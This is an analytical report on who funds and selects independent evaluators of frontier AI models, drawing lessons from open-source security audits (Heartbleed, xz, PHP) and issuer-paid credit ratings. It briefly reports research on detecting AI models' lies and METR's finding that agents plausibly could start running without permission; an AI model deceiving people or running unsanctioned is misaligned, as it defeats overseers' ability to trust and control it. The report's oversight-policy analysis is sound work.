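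The results are more useful for deciding what to spend on than for estimating how much a check would cost. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had built. The probes were also small, with at most 200,000 parameters, so the finding that computing mattered little for detecting lies covers the auditor's analysis but not the cost of running a frontier model through long tasks. The lie detectors also generalised poorly. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on new kinds, and extra data often lowered the score on new kinds. An auditor who wants to detect an unfamiliar kind of deception may have to pay for new methods as well as more transcripts.

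### Why rare faults are expensive to find

If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 uses, the 2,000 test items in the bill would have an 86% chance of exposing it at least once, assuming they resemble ordinary use. If the mistake happens once in 100,000 uses, that chance falls to 2%, yet a bank that uses the model a million times a day would encounter the mistake about ten times daily. Raising the chance of catching it to 95% would take about 300,000 test items, which would cost $45 million at $150 each.

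(The general rule is that an auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing a fault needs about 3/ε random tests, where ε is the share of uses in which it occurs.)

Measuring a rare problem can be harder still. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studies calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is 95% confident of a set of answers and 90% of them are correct, the gap is 5 percentage points. Wang shows that with fewer than about 1/ε correctly labelled test items, where ε is now the model's overall error rate, no method can detect a gap as large as ε itself. Estimating the gap to within a margin δ takes roughly

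m = Lε/δ³

items if the auditor takes questions as they come. L describes how sharply the gap can change as the model's confidence changes. If the auditor can choose each question in the light of earlier answers, concentrating on particular levels of confidence, the requirement drops to roughly

m = ε/δ².

Checking a more accurate model requires a finer margin, since a margin of 2 percentage points is too coarse when the model errs only 0.5% of the time. The table sets δ at half the error rate and L at 1. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the ratios between rows are more reliable than the numbers themselves.

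| Model's error rate | Margin | Items needed, taken as they come | Items needed, chosen by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 points | 3,200 | 80 |
| 0.5% | 0.25 points | 320,000 | 800 |
| 0.05% | 0.025 points | 32 million | 8,000 |

Each tenfold improvement in the model multiplies the data needed to check it by ten if auditors can choose their own questions, and by a hundred if they can't. At $150 an item, checking the middle model would cost $120,000 with that choice and $48 million without it. However, Wang finds no current evaluation framework that lets auditors choose their own questions at scale.

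Asking the model to grade itself doesn't remove the need for correct answers, or labels. Wang proves that, in the worst case, an auditor can't reliably estimate calibration without them, however many queries the auditor runs. The proof also applies to using a second AI model as judge, if that model has no independent knowledge of the answers. A judge that does know them is in effect supplying labels. Looking inside the model doesn't replace labels either, except in special cases. This is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' findings, because their lie detectors were trained on replies already labelled "honest" or "lie".

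The results cover only calibration and similar averages, and they assume that the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence, which limits their use in setting a budget. An auditor who wants to know whether a model will ever reveal a customer's password needs only one example, and skilled testers look where they expect to find it. This targeted search doesn't show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

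Some of the larger figures also need careful reading. Wang calculates that certifying a medical system to within 2 points for ten groups of patients, the smallest making up 5% of the population, would take 1.25 million labelled items, but only about 700,000 medical images are available. That total counts a separate sample for each group. A single random sample of 125,000 would contain enough patients from every group, so the available images would suffice. Wang's figure for a ten-step AI agent, which would cost 1,024 times as much to verify as a single model, is a worst case. When Wang measured a real chain of two models, the cost, which is proportional to a constant L, was about twice that of one model alone.

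### Who pays for the evaluations that developers publish

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* gives the best account of current funding. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traces each to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

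The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports these evaluators. The study found that funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if funders and evaluators had paired up at random.

The small amount of outside evaluation is fragile because it has few funders, and the loss of one large donor could remove evaluations from several developers' cards at once. But the study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss an evaluation that a developer commissioned and left out of its card, or a private audit for a bank. It also counts an afternoon's benchmark the same as months of work, so the 68% doesn't measure what share of the money, or of the careful checking, is internal.

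The proportions may also be changing. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, and developers now pay into a fund run through the Frontier Model Forum.

### How the main evaluators earn their income

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money, and METR refuses it. Most of METR's income comes from donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. The British government's AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In 2025 METR reported an annual operating budget of about $8.2 million, according to Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile on a site about nonprofits. That budget would pay for four of the checks costed above.

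METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI developers' employees. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, by METR's founder, describes an earlier policy that was open to such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. It does accept "significant free tokens", or free use of the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Refusing donations removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for model use it would otherwise have to buy.

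Apollo Research states in its published norms that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it generally asks the organisations it works for, including developers, to pay the market rate. It refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation.

Philanthropy helped build Apollo Research, including one grant of $2,178,700 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. But in January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, because it expected demand to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell software that monitors AI agents. It is offering the software first to companies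 leading in building or using such agents, which could include companies it evaluates. Its published norms cover grants and investments but don't mention product sales. It reserves two seats on its planned board for directors independent of the company and its funders, to protect its mission. It still expects philanthropy to support some of its research.

SecureBio's policy falls between the two. It asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment, refuses payment for other assessments, and discloses in each public report whether it was paid. It follows a standard it helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes the forum's proposals as minimum conditions for independence, covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and when staff should step aside. SecureBio and Apollo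 Research agree that pay must never depend on the findings. Ordinary payment from a developer might still bias an evaluator, but the evidence on this comes mainly from older industries.

Larger commercial firms work on contract for whoever hires them. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. The firm's head of AI complained to her that many existing evaluations focus on performance and neglect things like how often a model writes insecure code.

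Governments can spend much more than nonprofits. The British institute, which tests leading models before their release, had £66 million in 2025–26. DSIT (2025), the government department responsible for it, planned £60 million a year from then until 2029–30. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government has since pledged an additional £120 million ($161 million) in the October 2026 budget package, equal to two years of the planned budget. At that exchange rate, the planned £60 million a year is about $80 million, nearly ten times METR's 2025 budget. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time of DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, but it also does research, so dividing its budget by its number of tests would overstate the cost of each test.

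Taxpayers fund the institute. Two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a related project, a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, developers supply the models, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI can test them in classified settings. The published description mentions no fees.

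How evaluation is funded matters as well as how much money it gets. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds that grants for single projects in Africa have produced good evaluations but not lasting organisations. Between grants, nobody follows a model through its updates or keeps the expertise together. A project grant pays for the auditors' six months in the bill above, but not for the secure systems and private test sets they will need again next year.

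### What deployers spend

Deployers' spending is much harder to trace. System cards record what developers cite, so a study of cards will miss what a hospital or insurer paid to test its own product. Booz Allen's clients evidently pay for something, but Curi gives no amounts.

Organisations that fund AI projects in poorer countries are well placed to insist on a check, but *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) identifies none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. It estimates their dedicated spending on AI at $350 million to $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. Large philanthropic programmes ask applicants to show awareness of responsible AI, which costs far less than an evaluation.

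Commercial deployers may still be paying for tests. A bank has more to lose from a faulty model than a foundation does, and it may record its testing as ordinary software or compliance work. Someone raising money from the 40 deployers would have to ask each for its testing budget, then separate the tests of its own product from those that repeat what other deployers have already done on the shared model.

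### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Evaluators that don't take developers' money still face suspicion. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious danger. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is the spouse of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

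METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to judging what models can do. This reasonably explains the ties but doesn't show that they are harmless. A rule against taking developers' money doesn't cover marriages and former colleagues, so evaluators have to rely on disclosure and recusal for those.

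The opinion newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* criticises the donors. It says roughly a third of AI safety funding follows the recommendations of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that organisation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The newsletter claims that AI safety lacks the kind of safeguards that limit conflicts of interest in drug research, such as disclosure rules and independent review boards.

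METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio all have conflict-of-interest policies, so that criticism goes too far. But they wrote these policies themselves, and a policy about developers' money may not cover a donor with family ties to a developer. The criticism also applies more to some organizations than others. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its funders, but Epoch AI received $22.7 million from it in October 2026, nearly three times METR's 2025 budget.

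In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht raises a different worry, which would remain even if every donor were beyond reproach. Developers decide who gets access to their models and which findings appear in their system cards, and they have learned to use mildly frightening results to advertise how powerful their models are. The more often evaluations appear in this setting, the more they look like company publicity. Leicht doesn't blame only the evaluators for this.

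The critics who think effective altruists exaggerate the dangers of AI expect METR's findings to be too alarming, while those who think METR is too friendly with developers expect them to be too mild. METR concluded in 2026 that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running without permission on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. Either group could cite that conclusion to support its suspicions. Asking for a more independent evaluator won't resolve their disagreement unless the critics say whom it should be independent of. Adding donors with different views would answer the first complaint, and letting someone other than the developer decide on access would answer the second.

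## Relying on voluntary payment: the record of open-source security audits

Open-source software is the longest-running test of leaving checks to whoever is willing to pay. Anyone may read, copy and change its source code, the instructions that programmers write, for free, so an auditor needs nobody's permission. If users still don't have a program checked, lack of access can't be the reason, which makes free-riding easier to see here than in AI.

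A security hole can go unnoticed by people who merely use a program, so someone has to look for it, and a company that installs free software can easily assume that someone already has. In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond summed up a more hopeful view as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He argued that if enough people use and work on a program, somebody will soon notice each fault and somebody will see how to fix it. That may be true of faults that make a program crash. Anderson (2020), in *Economics*, a textbook chapter on security, blames many security failures on incentives, because the people who guard a system are often not the ones who suffer when it fails.

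### OpenSSL and the two-year hole

OpenSSL is a library of ready-made code that other programs use to encrypt traffic between websites and their visitors. By 2014 it was running on millions of web servers and mobile devices, according to Digital Trends. DW's *Firms to alleviate Heartbleed* describes OpenSSL's core team as a handful of programmers. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from contract work, but that money came from customers with their own particular needs.

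In March 2012 the OpenSSL team released a version with a new feature, the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was true. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and the secret keys that protect a site's traffic. The flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, went unnoticed for two years, although anyone could read the code. A Google researcher and a Finnish security company then found it independently, and it became public on 7 April 2014. O'Neill, a reporter at the Daily Dot, described it as a simple error that a small, overworked team of mostly volunteers had missed.

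Seventeen days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Its announcement, *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response*, names twelve founding backers, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon Web Services. Each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, which adds up to the $3.6 million reported in CRN's *Heartbleed Prompts Open Source Donation From Cisco, Other Tech Giants*. Digital Trends also counted Qualcomm and reported $3.9 million. By the time the fund chose its first projects, Adobe, Bloomberg, Hewlett-Packard and Salesforce had joined and the total was $5.4 million, according to eWEEK's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*. The Linux Foundation announced that OpenSSL would get two full-time developers.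 The fund also chose OpenSSH, which secures remote logins, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step.

The $5.4 million was spread over three years, so all the projects together received $1.8 million a year, less than the estimated cost of the single AI check above. Google or Microsoft could have paid the whole amount alone, so before Heartbleed these companies were waiting for each other, like the large banks in the volunteer's dilemma. Heartbleed probably ended the waiting in two ways. It made OpenSSL's lack of funding embarrassing to the companies that relied on it, and it prompted the Linux Foundation to collect the money through a standard pledge, so no company had to go first or fear paying more than its rivals.

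### Audits bought one at a time

Ordinary users have paid for an audit too. In October 2013 the cryptographer Matthew Green and the security researcher Kenneth White asked for donations to audit TrueCrypt, a free program for encrypting hard drives. Its developers were anonymous, and after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, people wondered whether it contained a backdoor, a deliberately hidden way in. Donors gave about $70,000, which paid for two limited reviews, neither of which found a backdoor. The security firm iSEC Partners examined the Windows driver and the code that starts an encrypted computer, and in April 2014 it reported 11 weaknesses, none rated high-severity. A year later NCC Group reported four more in the encryption itself, two rated high-severity.

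TrueCrypt's developers abandoned the program in May 2014, between the two reports. In September 2015 a Google researcher found a serious flaw in the Windows driver, which iSEC Partners had already examined. The donors got a fairly good answer to the question that had worried them, but the program was not safe. For most libraries, no question ever excites people enough to attract small donations.

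The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a small American nonprofit founded in 2015, has made such audits routine. It collects money from companies, foundations and governments, agrees on the scope with a project's maintainers (the people who look after its code), hires a security firm, and publishes the results once the maintainers have had time to fix the faults. OSTIF (2025) reports that it put $1.85 million into audits in 2024. It had 60 audits finished or under way that year, up from 25 the year before, though the 2024 work included light reviews of 25 AI projects. Another project in the 2024 work was nvm, a popular tool for JavaScript programmers that had never had a security audit.

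In 2025 the money rose to $2.8 million, of which 13% went on OSTIF's own overheads. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24 published audits and 231 findings: 16 critical or high, 34 medium, and 181 low or merely informational. Maintainers fixed all of the critical, high and medium ones and 80% of the rest. (On its website OSTIF gives a rate of over 98% for all findings, but the report's own figures work out at about 84%.)

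The value for money depends heavily on what is counted. OSTIF puts its 2024 cost at $3,700 for each fault fixed or testing tool added. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 50 faults of at least medium severity gives $56,000 each, which is somewhat too high because the budget also paid for audits still under way and for improvements to automatic testing. That budget covered 24 audits and work on about 50 projects, and was little more than the price of one thorough check of an AI model.

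### The later funders

The Linux Foundation folded the Core Infrastructure Initiative into the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in 2020. A related project, Alpha-Omega, makes larger grants to the most widely used software projects. According to OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Alpha-Omega invested $5.8 million in 14 critical projects during the year, and OpenSSF, which had 117 member organisations, awarded $663,248 to 14 technical initiatives. In 2026 the Linux Foundation announced another $12.5 million from AI and technology companies for the two bodies.

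The Sovereign Tech Agency spends German taxpayers' money on open-source software that the country relies on. OSTIF's *Report on Open Source Security Audits 2024-2025* (2026) puts the cost of the agency's audits at $642,000. The auditors reported 66 findings, 27 of them of medium severity or worse, which works out to about $24,000 for each of those 27. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for software that runs in data centres, pays for audits of its own projects. OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2026) reports that these audits found over 40 faults of medium severity or worse in 12 projects.

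| Funder | Who provides the money | Amount on record | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | Technology companies | $5.4 million raised by its first grants in 2014 | Developers' pay and outside reviews |
| Alpha-Omega | Technology and AI companies | $5.8 million in 2025 | Security work at 14 critical projects |
| OpenSSF | Member organisations | $663,248 in technical grants in 2025 | Shared tools and standards |
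| Sovereign Tech Agency | German taxpayers | $642,000 on audits through OSTIF, 2024–2025 | Audits and upkeep of neglected projects |
| Cloud Native Computing Foundation | Member companies | Over $3 million on its audit programme | Audits of its own projects |

None of these funders can compel anyone to contribute. The companies tend to support software they use, which leaves gaps where a program is important to many organisations but central to none. A government can fill such gaps, although most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay its taxes. When the Sovereign Tech Agency paid for an audit of PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of websites, every other country got the results for free.

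### What money for audits does not buy

Whoever attacked xz in 2024 exploited its maintainer's exhaustion. One unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, looked after xz, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control, which he did. In February and March 2024 Tan released versions of xz containing a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to xz, and reported the backdoor before the new versions had reached most servers.

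An audit in 2023 would have found no backdoor because Tan had not yet added it. Even an audit of the public code in March 2024 might have missed it, since Tan had disguised part of it as test data and put another part only in the packaged release. In 2023 Tan had also persuaded OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source software, to test xz without a feature that the backdoor later needed. Paying Collin for his time and finding him a vetted colleague might have helped. OSTIF's annual report now lists succession planning among the security trends for 2026.

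The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes two months of auditing in 2024 by the French security firm Quarkslab. The firm reported 27 issues, 17 of which had security implications, including three of high severity. It covered only the most critical parts of the code "due to budget constraints", and the foundation invited organisations to pay for auditing the rest.

While repairing one of these faults, a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if it ran out of space at the wrong moment. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that nobody could yet show how an attacker would exploit the problem, and that every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking third-party extensions. The security team needed consensus and couldn't agree on a fix. The few developers who understood that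 part of PHP had other duties, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a structural failure and blames the team's decision-making process and lack of resources. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, says more bluntly that officials took no action.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, working with AI tools, showed that the same fault let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent further ways to exploit it two weeks later. The foundation made the repair its top priority and released it on 21 October, a day early because details had leaked. Scribner (2026) reported in *Black October* that governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day. Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread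 PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that attackers were already using the flaws.

More money might have helped here if some of it had paid for work other than auditing. The 2024 audit would have been far more useful with a budget for two or three engineers to follow up its leads, and someone with the authority to choose between imperfect fixes. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP had to repair seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left by an incomplete fix in the October release.

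### AI makes the search cheap

Until recently, finding a serious fault took a specialist days or weeks. AI models have cut that time sharply. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model particularly good at finding faults that an attacker can exploit. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in cash. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that $2.5 million of the cash went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many widely used programs.

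Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within weeks, mostly in their own software. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running count of the results. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, recorded the count in May. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

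| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of fixes grew more than sixfold in five months, yet the backlog of reported but unfixed faults tripled. That backlog includes some faults that maintainers fixed without announcing it, and others reported so recently that maintainers have had little time to fix them. But as early as May, Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by sorting and repairing faults rather than finding them, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

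Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders had to take the data on trust. Anthropic's page lists coded fingerprints of more than 7,000 findings, which let anyone check that a finding published later matches what Anthropic recorded, but outsiders still can't judge the unpublished findings. Security firms hired by Anthropic confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The confirmed findings include faults that others had already reported or that maintainers won't bother to fix.

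Since 2016 Google has offered OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs programs on vast numbers of odd inputs to see whether they fail. In October 2025 Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that finds faults and writes repairs, and said it had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. OpenAI's programme, Patch the Planet, also works on repairs. Trail of Bits, a security firm that takes part, counts 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 projects, of which 1,357 have been confirmed and 466 repaired in the original software. The repaired bugs make up 23% of all reports, against 12% for Anthropic's programme. The two programmes count different things, so the gap is only weak evidence that sending a repair with the report helps.

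### Whether cheap checking ends free-riding

The volunteer's dilemma predicts part of what has happened. In the earlier example, 20 banks would each gain $10 million from a check. If AI cuts the price of a check from $2 million to $20,000, then by the same formula the chance that nobody checks falls from 18% to about 0.1%, and the expected number of checks rises from 1.6 to 5.6. The banks can tolerate the duplication because their expected total spending falls from $3.2 million to about $112,000. But somebody has to read all the reports, and in open source that is usually the maintainer.

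Duplicate reports have multiplied. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same faults (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). OpenSSL's security team told Poireault that its inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. If each took a working day to assess, the workload would have grown from less than half of one full-time job to more than three.

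Assessing a vulnerability report may take about a day. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. Once he knows that a fault is real, the repair is usually quick. For PHP, the repair was the hard part. A funder who wants to remove the bottleneck therefore has to ask each project where it is.

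Curl used to pay bug bounties, which are rewards for finding security flaws. These made sense while finding flaws took skill and time. AI then let people with neither submit convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist, and Stenberg ended the payments at the start of February 2026. Accurate reports have since largely replaced the false ones, but they still rarely include a fix, so a bounty for finding flaws now pays for the part of the work that has become easy.

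Less careful reports still burden other projects. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which the largest projects suffered most from low-quality AI output, and their maintainers ranked burnout as their main concern. Between July and late October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

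Organizations that find bugs can do some of the sorting themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic pays outside firms to check many of its findings, but it sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

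The best evidence that free-riding persists comes from comparing open-source projects with companies that repair their own code. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the contrast with open source largely to the fact that these businesses were repairing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic sells the tool those customers used, and the customers' vulnerabilities may have been easier to fix. Still, the explanation fits a comment to Poireault by Quincy Castro, security chief at the software company Chainguard, that banks now have AI models that find vulnerabilities the banks are "not equipped to fix".

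Repairs to shared code are a public good, just as audits are. AI has made it much more likely that somebody will search a popular program for faults, but every user can still leave it to others to sort through the reports and fix the code. At least five industry coalitions formed in mid-2026 to help with this work, and the American government began building a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports. Some of this work will serve paying customers first. For example, IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion to Lightwell, a project that concentrates on the open-source packages Red Hat's business customers use.

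A fix, even a free one, protects only the users who install it. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive fixes from the project. Another estimate suggested that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the fix. A shared budget for audits cannot make users install fixes, although it could pay for making updates easier.

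After the October outages, Quintin argued in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (2026) that corporations should contribute both money and people. A week before the outages, Daubois had made a similar appeal to businesses that rely on PHP, in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026). Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, doubted that it would work: "I worry that people will just not care enough", he said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026). Heartbleed suggests he may be too pessimistic about the first few months after a disaster, but it gives less reason to hope that people will care enough in the years before one.

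### What carries over to AI models

Users of AI models will probably also be slow to pay before a disaster and quicker afterwards. Someone organising a fund for the 40 deployers could prepare by writing the agreement and choosing the auditors in advance, so that the fund can put contributions to use as soon as they arrive. The PHP case also suggests setting aside part of the budget to follow up on the auditors' findings. A developer has paid staff who can make the repairs, so the fund might use that money to bring the auditors back to check whether the repairs worked.

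Cheap searching for flaws helps less with closed AI models than with open-source software. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz could investigate PHP because its code is public, and Freund could trace a half-second delay to its source. A deployer who notices something odd in a closed model can send it more questions but can't look inside. AI tools may cut the cost of an auditor's time, but they don't give the auditor access to the weights. If the developer refuses access, the tools will mostly produce more tests from outside, many of them duplicates.

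Outsiders can't repair a closed model. A bank with good engineers could write a fix for OpenSSL and offer it to everyone, but with a closed model it can only report the fault, add its own filters or switch to another supplier. Model faults are also harder to confirm. The Heartbleed bug worked the same way on every affected server, whereas a model may give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, so the developer can reasonably ask whether the result was a fluke.

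Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are closer to open-source software. Anyone can test them in depth and share the results. But people can't read billions of numbers the way they read code, so "many eyes" helps more with testing than with inspection. As with old versions of PHP, nobody can make people replace the faulty copies they already have.

A check on a closed AI model is easier to fund than an audit of open-source software. OpenSSL gave its code away and had no customers to bill for an audit, so it depended on the goodwill of companies that could use the code without paying. The developer of a closed model already collects money from every deployer and could add the cost of a check to the price.

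## Choosing who pays and who picks the auditor

If the developer pays for the $2 million check and adds the cost to its prices, each of the 40 deployers contributes about $50,000 on average, and none can avoid contributing except by giving up the model. That ends the free-riding, but the company being checked then pays its own auditor. How much harm this does depends on who picks the auditor, because the developer can reward a lenient auditor with another contract only if it does the picking, regardless of who pays.

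### Four possible payers

A developer that pays for an audit usually gives the auditor access, because it wants a report to show its customers. But it can limit that access wherever it likes, and an auditor who objects may lose the next job.

Deployers have more reason than the developer to want an accurate audit, since a faulty model damages their own products. But each would rather another deployer paid, and an auditor they hire has no right to enter the developer's offices. Deployers aren't entirely neutral either. A bank that has spent two years building a product on a model, for example, has reason to want a favorable report.

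Insurers have a financial interest in accurate checks because they lose money when a check misses something. Still, each insurer would prefer that a rival pay for the check. Insurers may also have little influence over the developer, because the policyholder is often the deployer.

Public funding prevents free-riding within a country because taxpayers can't decline to pay, though other countries can still read the published results without paying. A government can get access to the model by law, or by agreement, as the British and American institutes do. But it may not be impartial, because it may want its own country's AI companies to succeed or may already use the model in its ministries.

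### Why bond investors stopped paying for ratings

Credit rating agencies have charged both the people who use their checks and the borrowers they check. A rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, with AAA as the top grade. For about sixty years the American agencies sold ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and public bodies that sell bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

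The usual explanation is that photocopiers let subscribers copy the ratings and pass them around, so fewer investors needed to buy them. Arrow described this problem for information in general. The timing fits only loosely, because office photocopiers had been spreading since about 1960, and S&P went on charging investors for four years after Moody's stopped.

Other explanations focus on why issuers were willing to pay. In June 1970 the Penn Central railway went bankrupt and defaulted on about $80 million of short-term debt. Investors became wary, and sound borrowers had more to gain from a rating that set them apart. Regulation gave issuers another reason to pay. Since the 1930s American regulators had kept banks from buying low-grade bonds, so an issuer without a good rating lost an important group of buyers. That rule was more than thirty years old by 1970, so it is a better explanation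 of why agencies could charge issuers than of when they started to. Or an agency, like a newspaper with readers and advertisers, may simply charge whichever side will pay more.

These explanations are compatible. Copying would have made investors less willing to pay, while nervous buyers and regulators gave issuers a reason to. AI developers may likewise start paying readily once the law or large customers require a report, and they would then become the auditors' main clients.

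### Whether the payer changed the ratings

For four years, Moody's and S&P rated many of the same bonds, but Moody's charged issuers while S&P charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as a benchmark and found that S&P's were lower during this period. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only among bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or had lower credit quality.

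Since Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, changes in the economy can't easily explain the rise. The comparison doesn't show which agency was right, and S&P may have learned more about issuers once they became its customers. But better information should have lowered some ratings and raised others, and it's hard to see why that information would have varied with the fees.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two later studies that also suggest bias. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt resold as securities. The team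 that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades.

Ownership may matter as well as fees. After the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's employees testified that the culture changed when the company went public, and that the company encouraged staff to focus on revenue and market share. Apollo Research could face similar pressure because it decided to take investors' money.

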